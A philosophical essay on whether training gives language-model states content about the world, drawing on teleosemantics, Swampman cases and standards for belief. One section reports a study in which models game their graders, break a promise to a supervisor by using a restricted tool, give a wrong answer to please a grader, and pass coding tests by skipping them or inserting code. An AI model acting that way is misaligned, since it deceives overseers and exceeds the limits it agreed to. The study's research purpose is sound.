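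Selection does not seem to need random variation to give a trait a function. Pumping is the heart's function because it explains why hearts exist, and it would still explain this if mutations had been biased towards better hearts. Gradient descent may even explain more than natural selection does, because the update rule explains why a particular weight has the value it has. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, defends a broader version of the selected effects theory, and in later work Garson doubts that natural selection explains why any particular zebra has stripes, as opposed to why stripes are common.

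The gradient measures how a small change in a weight would affect the loss, whereas the heart's function depends on what hearts actually did. When w first rises from 0, it hasn't yet helped with anything. But if w drifts downwards later in the many thousands of training steps, the error grows and the next updates push it back up, so training is then keeping the weight high because of what the weight does.

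A greater obstacle is that a single network in training has no descendants, and Millikan and Neander tie functions to reproduction or copying. Garson argues that this restriction is arbitrary. Neurons don't reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do. An infant learns that a piercing cry brings its father more quickly than a soft one, so it keeps using the piercing cry. On Garson's theory, a trait's function is the activity that caused its differential reproduction or retention in a population.

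Retention alone is too broad a criterion for function. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but their hardness has no function. Garson initially excluded such cases by requiring a population whose members affect each other's chances of lasting, since one rock's erosion doesn't normally affect another's. Critics replied that rocks do affect each other's chances when they collide while rolling down a mountain or grind together in a tumbler. Garson accepts that one of these criticisms requires revising the theory substantially.

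The weights of a network do affect each other during training. Suppose two features both indicate the country. After one step each weight is 0.5, and together they give "Warsaw" a probability of 0.73 after a text about Poland. The next update to each weight is then 0.27, instead of the 0.38 it would be with only one feature, because the other weight has already reduced the error.

It is less clear what the members of the population are, because training changes a weight's value rather than eliminating the weight. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) suggests that the random initial weights supply many slight variants of useful and useless patterns, and that training amplifies the useful ones. On that reading, the members of the population are competing patterns of weights, and Garson's theory applies fairly naturally.

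Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that cumulative selection needs no population, only a system that varies, some states that last longer than others, and enough continuity for later changes to build on earlier ones. A combination lock with 23 wheels of letters illustrates the power of cumulative selection. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to hit a given phrase, but fixing each wheel once it was right would reduce that to about ten minutes. Arthur counts gradient descent as cumulative selection because weights far from their best values change quickly and those close to them change slowly. Arthur admits that the variation is biased, but compares it to selective breeding.

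That makes training a process that can produce adaptations, but not every such process produces functions in the sense teleosemantics needs. Arthur's definition also covers how reflective a planet is in a model where daisies regulate its temperature, and few people would say that a planet's reflectivity can malfunction. Persistence is also a poor guide to what a weight does, because a weight with no effect on the output has a gradient of zero and so persists as well as a perfectly adjusted one.

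Weight decay, a common addition to training, reduces this last problem. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step unless the gradient counteracts this. If the fraction were 1%, a weight that did nothing would lose half its value in about 69 steps. A weight that stays large usually does so because it keeps lowering the loss, which is close to what Garson means by retention.

Some critics question what training selects for more than whether it selects. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that had to find food and escape danger, and that it loses this credibility when applied to systems whose training rewards adequate language. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that training directs a model's states at something other than the world. Both objections could be right even if training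 gives those states functions.

### Old weights and new activations

Training retains weights, but the states that are supposed to represent Warsaw are temporary activations. A new sentence may produce activations that have never occurred before, and training can't have retained those. Goldstein and Levinstein's argument has this gap because it assigns functions to weights but content to activations.

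Millikan can reply that a new thing may get a function from the mechanism that makes it. A honeybee dances to tell other bees where to find nectar, and the direction and length of its run correspond to the direction and distance of the flowers. Even if a dance is the first ever to indicate a particular spot, it has the function of indicating that spot because evolution favoured a mechanism whose dances follow this rule. Roloff defends functions of this kind in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*.

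In a language model, the weights correspond to the dance mechanism and the activations correspond to the dances. If training kept certain weights because the activations they produced varied with the country the text was about, then a new activation from those weights has the function of varying in the same way. It misrepresents if it has the value for Poland when the text is about Peru.

This reply works only if the weights follow a general rule. If they stored a separate response for each training text, their history would not determine what the response to a new text ought to be. The maps that Gurnee and Tegmark found give some support for a general rule, because a single linear rule covered tens of thousands of places. But a regular pattern in the activations doesn't establish that training retained the weights because they produce it.

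Derived functions also offer a way around the requirement for reproduction. Brandon Conley argued against Garson that a synapse, which doesn't reproduce, can get a function from the brain mechanism that shaped it, which evolved by ordinary natural selection. For a language model, the corresponding mechanism would be the training algorithm. Programmers have copied gradient descent from project to project because of the networks it produces, so the algorithm has a history of reproduction even though the network doesn't.

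People chose to copy the algorithm, which seems to make the model's functions depend on human thoughts, and a naturalistic theory can't allow that. Garson answers a similar worry by saying that minds may take part in a selection process without the resulting function depending on what anyone now thinks. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* traces the chain from a model through gradient descent and its human designers back to evolution, but treats it as unnecessary to the theory. That seems sensible, because if retention during training is enough to confer a function, the designers' history is irrelevant and derived functions are needed only for the activations.

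### Functions and by-products

The heart's thumping carries information about how fast the heart is beating, but evolution didn't retain hearts because they thump. Many states in a language model may likewise carry information that isn't the reason training retained them.

Some information comes with the input, such as the information about latitude in the embedding of "Warsaw". Training may also add information by accident. An update that makes one feature vary with the country usually changes weights that contribute to other features. Those features may then vary with the country too, although no later layer responds to them. If a match with the world is only a side effect of a match with word statistics, as Williams suggests, it would also be a by-product.

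An intervention can show that the model uses a state now, but not why the state is there. Suppose a feature helps a model predict French text, and users later invent a puzzle in which the same feature is useful. Editing the feature would change the model's answers to the puzzle, but training did not retain the feature because it helped solve the puzzle.

Researchers could learn more about how a state arose by examining checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training. The formula for Δv suggests one of the tests in the table. If a feature persists because later layers respond to it, blocking that response should remove the updates that sustain the feature.

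| Test | Result if training retained the state for its information | Result if the state is a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and edit the state at successive checkpoints | As the output comes to depend on the state, loss falls on the relevant texts and the state becomes more accurate | The state becomes readable, but editing it has little effect on the output |
| At one checkpoint, block the later layers' response to the state and recompute the updates to the weights that produce it | The updates shrink or change direction | The updates stay about the same |
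| Continue training on texts where the information no longer helps | The state fades or changes, especially with weight decay | The state lasts as long as whatever produces it |

None of these tests is decisive alone. For example, a state could fade because the new texts disrupted something else, so researchers would need a comparison run in which the information stayed useful.

Some existing experiments suggest that training gives internal states a function. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* considers it reasonable to assume that Othello-GPT acquired its model of the board because this improved its predictions beyond a certain point. The MetaOthello experiments support that assumption, since the models learned to track a second board mainly where doing so improved their predictions. However, those experiments compared games rather than checkpoints.

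Goldstein and Levinstein describe a more direct observation of training, from a 2023 study by Neel Nanda and others in which a small model learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic we do with hours on a clock. The model first memorised answers, then switched to a general method that places numbers on a circle. Weight decay gradually removed the memorised answers once the model could do without them. The circle survived because it reduced the loss with smaller weights, which is good evidence that it had a function in the selected-effects sense. Outsiders usually can't run comparable tests on a feature such as "Texas" in a commercial chatbot, because companies rarely publish their checkpoints.

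### Swampman and Swamp LLM

If content depends on history, two physically identical systems can differ in whether they represent anything. In the best-known example, which Donald Davidson described in 1987, lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence produces an exact duplicate of a living person. This duplicate, called Swampman, walks, talks and seems to recognise old friends, but has no evolutionary ancestors and has never learned anything. On the usual versions of teleosemantics, Swampman's brain states have no functions, so they are not about anything.

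Coelho Mollo and Millière construct the equivalent case for language models by comparing M1, a normally trained model, with M2, an untrained network whose random initial weights happen to be identical to M1's. Given "The capital of Poland is", both answer "Warsaw". They conclude that M1's states can represent things in the world but M2's can't, because without a history of selection there is no principled way to sort M2's outputs into successes and failures. An ordinary copy of M1 differs from M2 because its weights result from the original's training.

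They also say that M2's states have no causal or informational relations to the world, at least at first. Once M2 processes texts that people have written, however, its activations vary with the city under discussion exactly as M1's do, and a probe would be just as accurate. M2's weights still have no connection with Poland, whereas M1's would have been different if Poland had a different capital.

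Those who accept history as a condition have a good reply to the complaint that it is counterintuitive. On Garson's account, having a function is a historical property, like being someone's sibling. Two people could be physically identical even though only one of them is your sister. Millikan and others also present their theories as accounts of what representation is, much as chemistry explains what water is, so an intuition about an impossible creature is weak evidence against them.

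Shea takes a milder position, as do Coelho Mollo and Millière. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea holds that Swampman has no settled contents at first but acquires them by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give M2's states functions. It is a little strange that M2's states would come to represent things this way, because M2 already predicts text as well as M1 and further training of the same kind might hardly change its weights.

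Philosophers who reject the condition can treat M1 and M2 alike. Yetman's sufficient conditions concern the information a state carries and how it is used, rather than how the state arose. Harding's tests would give identical results for both models, since every probe and edit would work the same way. On this view, what a state represents depends on what it does now, and the researcher or user can supply the standard of success if M2's history doesn't provide one.

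The better verdict depends on what we want content to explain. The same account of features and layers explains why M1 or M2 printed "Warsaw" on one occasion, and history adds nothing to it. But the two models need different explanations of why their answers about capitals are so often right. M1 was trained on texts by people who knew the capitals, while M2 is right by an enormous coincidence.

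## What training selects for: patterns of text or facts about the world

Even if training gives a model's internal states functions, those functions might concern only text. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but most people still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name capitals but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

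Williams uses Shea's theory to choose between these descriptions. In that theory, a success is an outcome of the kind that reinforced the behaviour in the past, so for a model we need to know why training reinforced the answer "Warsaw".

In pretraining, the answer is the next word in the text. Suppose that 80% of the texts written after the move say "Warsaw", 20% say "Kraków", and a new model trains on them. If it gives "Warsaw" a probability of p and "Kraków" the rest, its average loss is

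−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

Suppose 80% of the training texts complete a certain sentence with "Warsaw", and that this is false. The average pretraining loss on that word is lowest when the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.8. The same would be true if the texts were right, so pretraining does not penalize a common continuation for being false. Williams concludes that a purely pretrained model's task is to produce probable text, and by that standard "Warsaw" is still a success.

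Post-training can introduce a different standard, because human judges may mark an answer down for being false. Williams therefore holds that post-trained models can have the task of giving true answers, at which "Warsaw" would be a failure. But a model's overall task doesn't determine the function of each state inside it. A model might track real capitals to help predict text, or track only what pleases its judges even though its developers aim for truth.

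### Proximate and ultimate functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's proximate function. The model's ultimate functions are the broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing real situations accurately. Similarly, a heart's proximate function is to contract, and its ultimate function is to move blood. Success at predicting tokens depends only on text, so for a state to have content about the world, it needs an ultimate function whose success depends on something besides text.

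In the version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two arguments that language models have such functions. They consider the argument from post-training more straightforward and offer the argument from pretraining more tentatively.

### The argument from post-training

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Preference training reinforces internal states that make the preferred answers more likely.
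2. When judges prefer answers for their accuracy, which answers they prefer depends on how the world is.
3. Training therefore retains some states because they carry information about the world.
4. A state that training retains because it carries certain information has the function of carrying it.
5. So some of the model's states have the function of carrying information about the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to fit judges' comparisons without training a second network to predict them. In their example, judges see pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the usual DPO loss is

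−log σ(β[log(P(a)/P₀(a)) − log(P(b)/P₀(b))])

Here P₀ is the probability the model gave an answer before this training, P is the probability it gives now, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant β controls how closely the model must stick to its original behaviour. Suppose β is 1, the model initially gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.6 and "Kraków" 0.3, and the judges, who have heard the news, prefer "Kraków". The loss starts at −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, the loss falls to −log 0.8, or about 0.22. States that help the model make such changes across many questions would acquire the function of tracking the facts.

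The argument applies only to subjects where the judges cared about accuracy. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training for helpfulness can work similarly, because advice about a leaking tap is helpful only if it stops the leak.

Grindrod finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should determine whether a model's states have content, when models are already impressive after pretraining. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's impressiveness has little to do with whether its states have content. Simple animals have states with content, and a complex machine might produce impressive outputs without having any such states.

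The reply is right, but Grindrod's point raises the harder question of whether post-training gives existing states new functions. If a state that distinguishes capitals already exists before post-training, post-training may only change how later layers use it. Pretraining would then explain why the state exists. The state could still gain a new function, as a penguin's wing did, but only if post-training helped to maintain or reshape it. Better answers after post-training don't show that this happened, so researchers would need to compare the state itself at checkpoints before and after.

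### Whether judges reward truth or approval

In direct preference optimization (DPO), facts about Poland's capital affect the training formula only through judges' choices between answers. If the capital moved and the judges hadn't heard, they would prefer "Warsaw", and training would make the true answer less likely. In the more common method, a second network learns to predict the judges' preferences, and its mistakes add to theirs.

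Suppose the judges are right about 90% of questions. A model that always told the truth would win their approval 90% of the time, while one that always told them what they believed would win it every time. This difference matters more when the judges share a misconception, because training then consistently rewards the model for repeating it. If each judge makes different mistakes, the model can't predict them, and telling the truth remains the best way to win approval. The second premise of the argument is therefore more likely to hold for some subjects than for others.

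"What the judges believe" is a serious rival to "what is true" as an account of what training selected for, because a model gets the full reward for a convincing falsehood. A defender of "what is true" can say that the facts still explain the training, since before the move the judges approved of "Warsaw" because they had learned the capital from accurate atlases and teachers. The facts about food explain the frog's signal in a similar way, but a pellet has never fed a frog, so the frog's case has no counterpart to the rewarded falsehood.

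The third premise has a separate weakness. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. Similarly, judges might reward only true answers and still reinforce a state that tracks something correlated with truth, such as the phrasing of a reliable source.

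### Models that side with their graders

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research tested whether models act on what they believe a grader rewards. A grader here is any automated process that scores a model's outputs. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets beliefs about it guide behaviour. A reward-seeking model is hard to recognise because it behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards that behaviour.

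They therefore made the two come apart. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, according to which graders reward one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. If f is the first style, G is the grader and D is the developer, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D doesn't − rate of f when D prefers f and G doesn't

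A model that ignored both preferences would score zero, and one that always followed the grader would score 100 percentage points. The comparison matters because documents about a coding style might make a model use that style more for other reasons, for instance just because they mention it. The researchers didn't state the preferences in a prompt, since a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

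They applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that rewarded success at tasks and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average grader gap tended to grow during training. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set the developer against the user, or either of them against a fictional EU law.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

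| Checkpoint | After documents saying graders reward finishing the task | After documents saying graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, Højmark and colleagues describe a user who asked for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers. The late checkpoint reasoned about the grader and answered "4".

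These results are good evidence that training can make behaviour depend more on beliefs about the grader. They are only indirect evidence about function, because the experiment measured what models did, not which internal states training had retained or why. The checkpoints were also trained on tasks, not on judges' comparisons of answers for accuracy.

Even a model that seeks only reward may need states that track facts. A student who cares only about marks still has to learn that Warsaw is the capital of Poland if the examiner knows it. That knowledge is about Poland, even though the student acquired it to get marks. A state whose function was to track a grader would also be about something outside text, but that would be the grader rather than Warsaw.

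### Outcomes that a program can check

When a program can check the answers to training problems, the reward doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. In a coding problem, the model writes a program and the training software runs it against a set of tests. Changing "<" to "<=" adds only one character, but it may make the program crash. Training could therefore favor a state that carries information about whether the program will crash, because that state would predict the reward better than any surface feature of the code. This is a strong case for the state having a function beyond predicting text, since success depends on what a computer does when it runs the code.

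The reward is still for passing the tests, which a model can sometimes do without solving the problem. Højmark and colleagues mention that a model can learn to add an instruction that makes the testing software skip the difficult tests. In one of their transcripts, a model put irrelevant code into its answer because a hidden grading file checked for it. A state that supports such tricks has the function of tracking how the tests work.

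Training on checked outcomes also does little to select for representations of cities. The program marks an answer about Poland's capital by comparing it with a stored answer that someone wrote. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, the program would still reward "Warsaw" if its answer key were out of date, just as an uninformed judge would.

### The argument from pretraining

The argument from pretraining doesn't need judges or graders:

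1. Pretraining favours internal states that let the model predict varied text efficiently.
2. In some domains, the most efficient way to predict text is to track the hidden causes that produced it.
3. In those domains, pretraining therefore retains some states because they carry information about those causes.
4. A state that training retains because it carries certain information has the function of carrying it.
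5. So pretraining alone can give states functions that concern more than text.

The case for the second premise is that there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. Suppose 200 countries each have one capital, and writers have 1,000 ways of stating which city it is. Memorising every sentence would mean storing 200,000 sentences. Storing the capitals and the phrasings separately would take only 1,200 items, and would also help with combinations missing from the training texts.

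Coelho Mollo and Millière support this with a result by Delétang and colleagues (2024), who showed that minimising the prediction loss is equivalent to compressing the text as far as possible. The higher the probability a model gives to the word that comes next, the fewer bits a good code needs to store that word. When one hidden cause shapes many sentences, recording the cause once can save bits on all of them.

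They limit the conclusion to some domains. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which is trained on game transcripts. These transcripts follow strict rules, so tracking the board is an efficient way to predict moves, but ordinary text has few such rules.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire temporary functions while it processes a prompt. If the prompt pairs colour names with their amounts of red, green and blue, whether the next answer is right depends on the colour. Some small transformers learn to carry out something like gradient descent within a single run, and they think a similar process could select activations that suit the task. This is the weakest part of their case, because the examples in the prompt can guide the computation, but the outcome of the new answer doesn't reinforce the activations that produced it. Any function those activations have more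 likely comes from the weights, which earlier training shaped to use such examples.

### Whether a means to prediction has its own function

A list of what writers believe the capitals to be would be just as short as the example's list of actual capitals, and it would predict the text better wherever the writers are wrong. After Poland moves its capital, the entry that gives the lowest loss is "Warsaw". Writers' beliefs are hidden causes of the text and lie outside it, but tracking those beliefs does not by itself make a state about Poland.

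Williams describes how a model could still use facts to predict a wrong answer. It might retrieve a country's real capital and then adjust its answer to imitate a character who is bad at geography. This would be efficient if the training texts came from writers who made many different mistakes, because the model could store the facts once and adjust for each kind of writer. It would help less with a mistake that many writers share, such as thinking Sydney is Australia's capital.

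A state in a language model could have the function of matching facts about the world, even though pretraining rewards only lower loss. Natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, yet the frog's signal isn't about offspring. Parts and states have more specific functions because they contribute to the final result in specific ways. If a state lowered the loss by matching real capitals, it could have the function of matching them, although the loss measures only text. Similarly, where training rewards judges' approval, a state might help to gain that approval by tracking facts, and so could have the function of tracking them.

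Grindrod's further argument against pretraining is that success at prediction doesn't require any connection with the world. A model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing would presumably learn to predict that language very well. This is a good reason to deny that prediction always creates content about the world, but it doesn't show that training on texts about real countries can't. If frogs had evolved in a tank where the small, dark, moving things were edible pellets, their signal might have meant "pellet", but that doesn't change what the signal means in frogs that evolved by eating flies.

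So the argument from pretraining depends on how particular states lowered the loss. Williams's proposed experiment, which adjusts activations to fit either the real capitals or the word statistics, would help to find out, but it has to measure success by the same standard used in training. For a purely pretrained model, that means testing which adjustment makes the model better at predicting probable text, not which produces more true answers. Williams criticises the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues for scoring pretrained models by whether they named the right country.

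In a 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a third possibility, that models have "alien" contents, which don't match human concepts because the pressures of training are so different from those on humans. For example, a state might track what a careful encyclopedia would say about a place, which usually agrees with the facts and with common usage but is not the same as either.

### Lucky Pre-Training

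The two arguments lead to different conclusions about a thought experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière call Lucky Pre-Training. One model, M1, goes through pretraining and post-training. Another, M2, goes through only pretraining but, by coincidence, ends up with exactly the same weights as M1. Unlike the Swamp LLM, whose weights were random, M2 has a history of learning.

If only post-training can provide functions that concern the world, M1 has states about Poland and M2 has none. If pretraining can provide some of them, M2 has those but lacks the ones M1 got from preference training. In either case, as with the Swamp LLM, no experiment on the two models could tell them apart. If Poland's capital moved to Kraków, the state behind the answer "Warsaw" might misrepresent Poland in M1 but still perform its function in M2.

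This verdict is less strange than it looks, because post-training usually moves a model away from the weights that best predict ordinary text. If M2's pretraining continued, its weights would probably drift away from M1's, so the process that produced M2 would not have maintained the features that preference training maintained in M1. The case does show a practical problem with this kind of theory, which is that researchers who have a model's weights but no record of its training may be unable to tell what its states represent.

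### The history of the words

Many people will feel that the answer "Warsaw" is false once the capital has moved, whichever model gives it. Grindrod's account of borrowed meaning can explain why without assuming anything about the content of the model's states. It draws on Ruth Millikan's theory of language, which applies the idea of selection to words. People keep reproducing a word or a grammatical form because it serves both speakers and hearers. Statements, for example, survive because they often give hearers true beliefs, which they do by corresponding to how things are.

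On this view, a model's output belongs to the same lineage as human uses of a word if the word's past usefulness helps explain why the model produced it. "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" then has the same truth value whether a person, M1 or M2 produces it. Our reaction to the sentence therefore doesn't show whether the state that produced it has the function of tracking capitals.

*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* criticizes this account, arguing that most expressions have several possible interpretations and that only a speaker's intentions can settle which is correct. For example, "Warsaw" can refer to the capital of Poland or to a city in Indiana. Grindrod replies that later events, such as how the conversation continues, might settle the reference instead.

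The blog post *LLMs and meaning (again)* objects that if a large model's output is meaningful, the output of much simpler models must be too. Grindrod wants to exclude a program that picks each word by looking only at the previous one, arguing that it hasn't captured the factors that explain why people use the word, whereas a large model may have. This is a claim about what the model has learned, so the difference between the two programs again depends on their internal states.

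### Cojocariu's objection

Cojocariu accepts that training is a form of selection but argues that teleosemantics doesn't extend to language models. A frog has to represent the same world that selects among frogs, and its own survival sets the standard of success. A language model would also have to represent the world, but it learns from text and is rewarded for producing suitable language, and its standard of accuracy comes from human raters, who have their own contact with the world. Even when a rater checks a fact, the model receives only a number that scores a piece of text. Cojocariu concludes that the model derives its connection to the world from the raters.

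Cojocariu also distinguishes having causes in the world from being coupled to it. When a fly leaves the frog's view, the frog's detector stops responding. The fires that people have written about partly shaped a model's weights, but the weights don't change when a fire goes out.

Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. Their language soon adapts to weak gravity, dust storms and a lethal outdoors, but the model keeps suggesting a step outside for some fresh air until someone trains it on texts the settlers have written. A current chatbot would probably avoid that mistake if the prompt mentioned Mars, since people on Earth have written a great deal about the planet. But it would still miss anything new, just as it would miss the move to Kraków.

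However, a state can be out of date and still have content. A person's memory of a house doesn't change when the house burns down, but it is still about the house. Similarly, if the model's states are about Earth, we should expect it to make mistakes on Mars.

The point about borrowed standards is more serious, but a standard of success can come from someone else. A dog learns to sniff out explosives because a handler rewards it, and the handler's purposes decide what counts as success. The dog's alerts are about explosives even though its survival didn't depend on them, so an argument that rules out borrowed standards would wrongly rule out this case too.

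The dog does smell the explosives, whereas a text-only model has only reports. Cojocariu's remaining objection is that the model lacks direct contact with what the reports describe, but the selected-effects theory doesn't require such contact. On that theory, a state's function depends only on why the state persisted, and the reason can involve distant things if they made a difference to training. The requirement of direct contact comes from Cojocariu's separate view that organisms connect with the world through experience before they represent anything. Someone who rejects that view can accept everything Cojocariu says about how models learn and still hold that some of the models' states have the function of tracking facts.

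## Coherent reasoning and the standards for belief-like states

A state can have the function of tracking a fact and still affect only one behavior. A signal in a frog's brain carries information about flies, triggers a tongue strike and exists because it helped earlier frogs catch food, but the frog may have no other use for it. Someone who believes that there is soup in the fridge can eat it, offer it to a guest or conclude that nobody needs to cook. The coherence condition requires some of this flexibility, so a state must combine with other states roughly as reasons do.

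### Fodor's third condition

Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, quote a passage where Fodor lists three essential properties of beliefs and desires. He says that we can evaluate these states against the world, as when we call a belief true or false, that they have causal powers, and that the generalisations of common-sense psychology are largely true of them. For example, someone who believes that the museum closes on Mondays and learns that today is Monday will usually conclude that it is closed. If they want to see the paintings, they will usually wait until Tuesday.

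A physical system can follow patterns of coherent reasoning without anything inside it understanding what they mean. *Does Semantics Run the Psyche* (2015) describes the view that a thought's content has effects through a syntactic structure that reflects the content. A program that stores "P and Q" can copy out "P" by responding only to the shapes of the symbols, and whenever "P and Q" is true, "P" will be true too. A language model's activations are lists of numbers rather than sentences, but they could still follow each other in ways that make sense given what they represent.

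Suppose an activation varies with the country a text is about, produces the answer "Warsaw" when someone asks for Poland's capital, and exists because training reinforced it for doing so. Suppose also that the model, when told that a president works in the capital of Poland, fails to infer that the president works in Warsaw. The activation would meet several of the other conditions for representation, but it would be more like a phrase learned by heart than a belief about Poland.

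Goldstein and Levinstein treat Fodor's requirement as a condition on genuine representation. This seems too strong, because Fodor's list concerns beliefs and desires, and place cells in a rat's brain could represent places without taking part in anything like common-sense reasoning. Jones and colleagues point out that Fodor stipulates the list instead of arguing for it. So a state that fails this condition might still represent something, though we would have less reason to call it belief-like.

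A 2023 experiment by Musker and Pavlick, described by Goldstein and Levinstein, provides some evidence that models follow folk patterns of reasoning. In a story, Jane ties thick cloth to a long stick to wipe up a spill, and John later uses the object on another spill. The question is whether the object is a mop. According to a theory of how people use such words, Jane's purpose should matter little once we know what the object is like and what John does with it. Musker and Pavlick changed one element of such stories at a time. Each change made GPT-4 less willing to apply the word, but changes to the object's structure or the user's actions had larger effects than changes to the maker's purpose. This matches the human pattern, but Musker and Pavlick looked only at GPT-4's answers and did not conclude that it builds causal models.

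Coherence can also come from software around the model. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents can have beliefs and desires. A language agent is a program that combines a language model with stored sentences about the agent's situation and plans, which its designers make function as beliefs and desires do in common-sense psychology. If the argument succeeds, the belief-like states may be the stored sentences, in which case it would tell us little about the model's activations.

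### Meaning as a place in a network

In conceptual role semantics, a family of theories, a state's place in a network of inferences also determines what the state means. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, explains that this role includes the effects a thought would have had in other circumstances as well as its actual effects. For example, a symbol means "and" if a thinker infers P-symbol-Q from P and Q, and infers both P and Q from P-symbol-Q. Students seem to learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" similarly, by using them together to solve problems, since nobody can define these words without using others from the same group.

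The theory is attractive for text-only models because it seems not to require contact with the world. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill used it in 2022 to set aside worries about grounding, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) mention in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Under this theory, a state would mean Warsaw because it leads from "She lives in Warsaw" to "She lives in Poland", "She can take the tram to the Vistula" and similar conclusions.

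But inferences don't determine whether a thought is true. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986), two teenagers on different planets are exact duplicates, and each thinks "Michael Jackson struts" about the singer on their own planet. The singer on Earth struts, but the one on the other planet has a stuntman do it for him. The teenagers make all the same inferences, yet only the Earth teenager's thought is true.

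Many defenders of the theory therefore add a second factor, such as a causal link, to connect the network to the world. Others, following Gilbert Harman, extend the role itself to include causes and effects outside the head. Either way, a text-bound model again needs a link to Warsaw, and its inferences cannot show whether it has one. The same pattern of inferences could connect states about Warsaw to states about Poland, or states about texts that mention "Warsaw" to states about texts that mention "Poland".

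*Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic* defends a purely internal version of conceptual-role semantics, on which truth conditions are available only from a third-person point of view. This may be enough to explain how a system uses language. But it can't be a complete naturalistic theory of content if the third person's thoughts have to supply the connection between the system's states and the world.

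Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different objection, about holism. If every inference contributes to a state's meaning, then a model that learns one new fact about Warsaw's trams has a new concept of Warsaw. Every step of training would change what all the model's states mean, and two chatbots could never disagree about Warsaw because they would not mean the same thing by "Warsaw". One reply is to count only some inferences, such as those that hold by meaning alone, but W. V. Quine cast doubt on whether we can separate these from the rest. Another is to require similar meanings instead of identical ones. The second reply is better for language models, since two models can make most of the same inferences about Warsaw, which is enough to compare them.

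The theory also needs a way to identify which inferences are mistakes. If a model infers "Sydney is Australia's capital" from "Sydney is Australia's largest city", it may be reasoning badly about capitals, or the state we interpret as "capital" may mean something closer to "main city". Block notes that every naturalistic theory has some version of this problem, and calls conceptual role semantics more a framework than a finished theory.

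### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein include coherence, in a form researchers can test, among four standards for belief-like states. They ask whether a model internally marks statements as true or false and uses these marks when generating text. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on it. For example, an economist can ask someone how probable a claim is and pay $1 − (1 − x)² if the claim is true and $1 − x² if it is false, where x is the stated probability. A person who wants money does best by giving their honest estimate, but a model can't receive the payment.

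The table gives a test for each standard and a hypothetical state that would fail it while doing well on the others.

| Standard | Requirement | Test | A state that fails only this standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on subjects the model should know about | Compare a probe's verdicts with settled facts | It marks what is true in a novel's invented world, and guides the model in writing the novel |
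| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together across negations, combinations and rewordings | Compare the verdicts on a statement, its negation and its paraphrases | It marks whether the main words belong together, and ignores "not" |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding it works on every subject | Train a probe on cities and test it on numbers | It points one way for truths about cities and the opposite way for truths about numbers |
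| Use | The model relies on it as it would on a belief | Switch it from "true" to "false" and see whether performance falls as expected | It copies the model's truth code, but no later layer responds to it |

All four standards come in degrees. Coherence has the advantage that researchers can test it without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state should assign "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1. If it assigns 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Proust was a French author", it should assign the two together a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, whichever order they come in. The truth probes that failed on negated sentences did not meet the coherence standard.

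Accuracy alone can't separate truth from popular belief, because the two mostly coincide on settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein hope that requiring all four standards will exclude rivals that can meet each one alone, but popular belief is hard to exclude. Suppose a state records the share of people who accept a statement. If a third of people accept both A and B, a third accept only A and a third accept only B, the state assigns 2/3 to A, 2/3 to B and 1/3 to A and B together. These numbers satisfy the laws of probability, as such shares always do if each person is consistent. The state could cover every subject, and it would be very useful for predicting text. To rule it out, researchers need questions about popular misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA.

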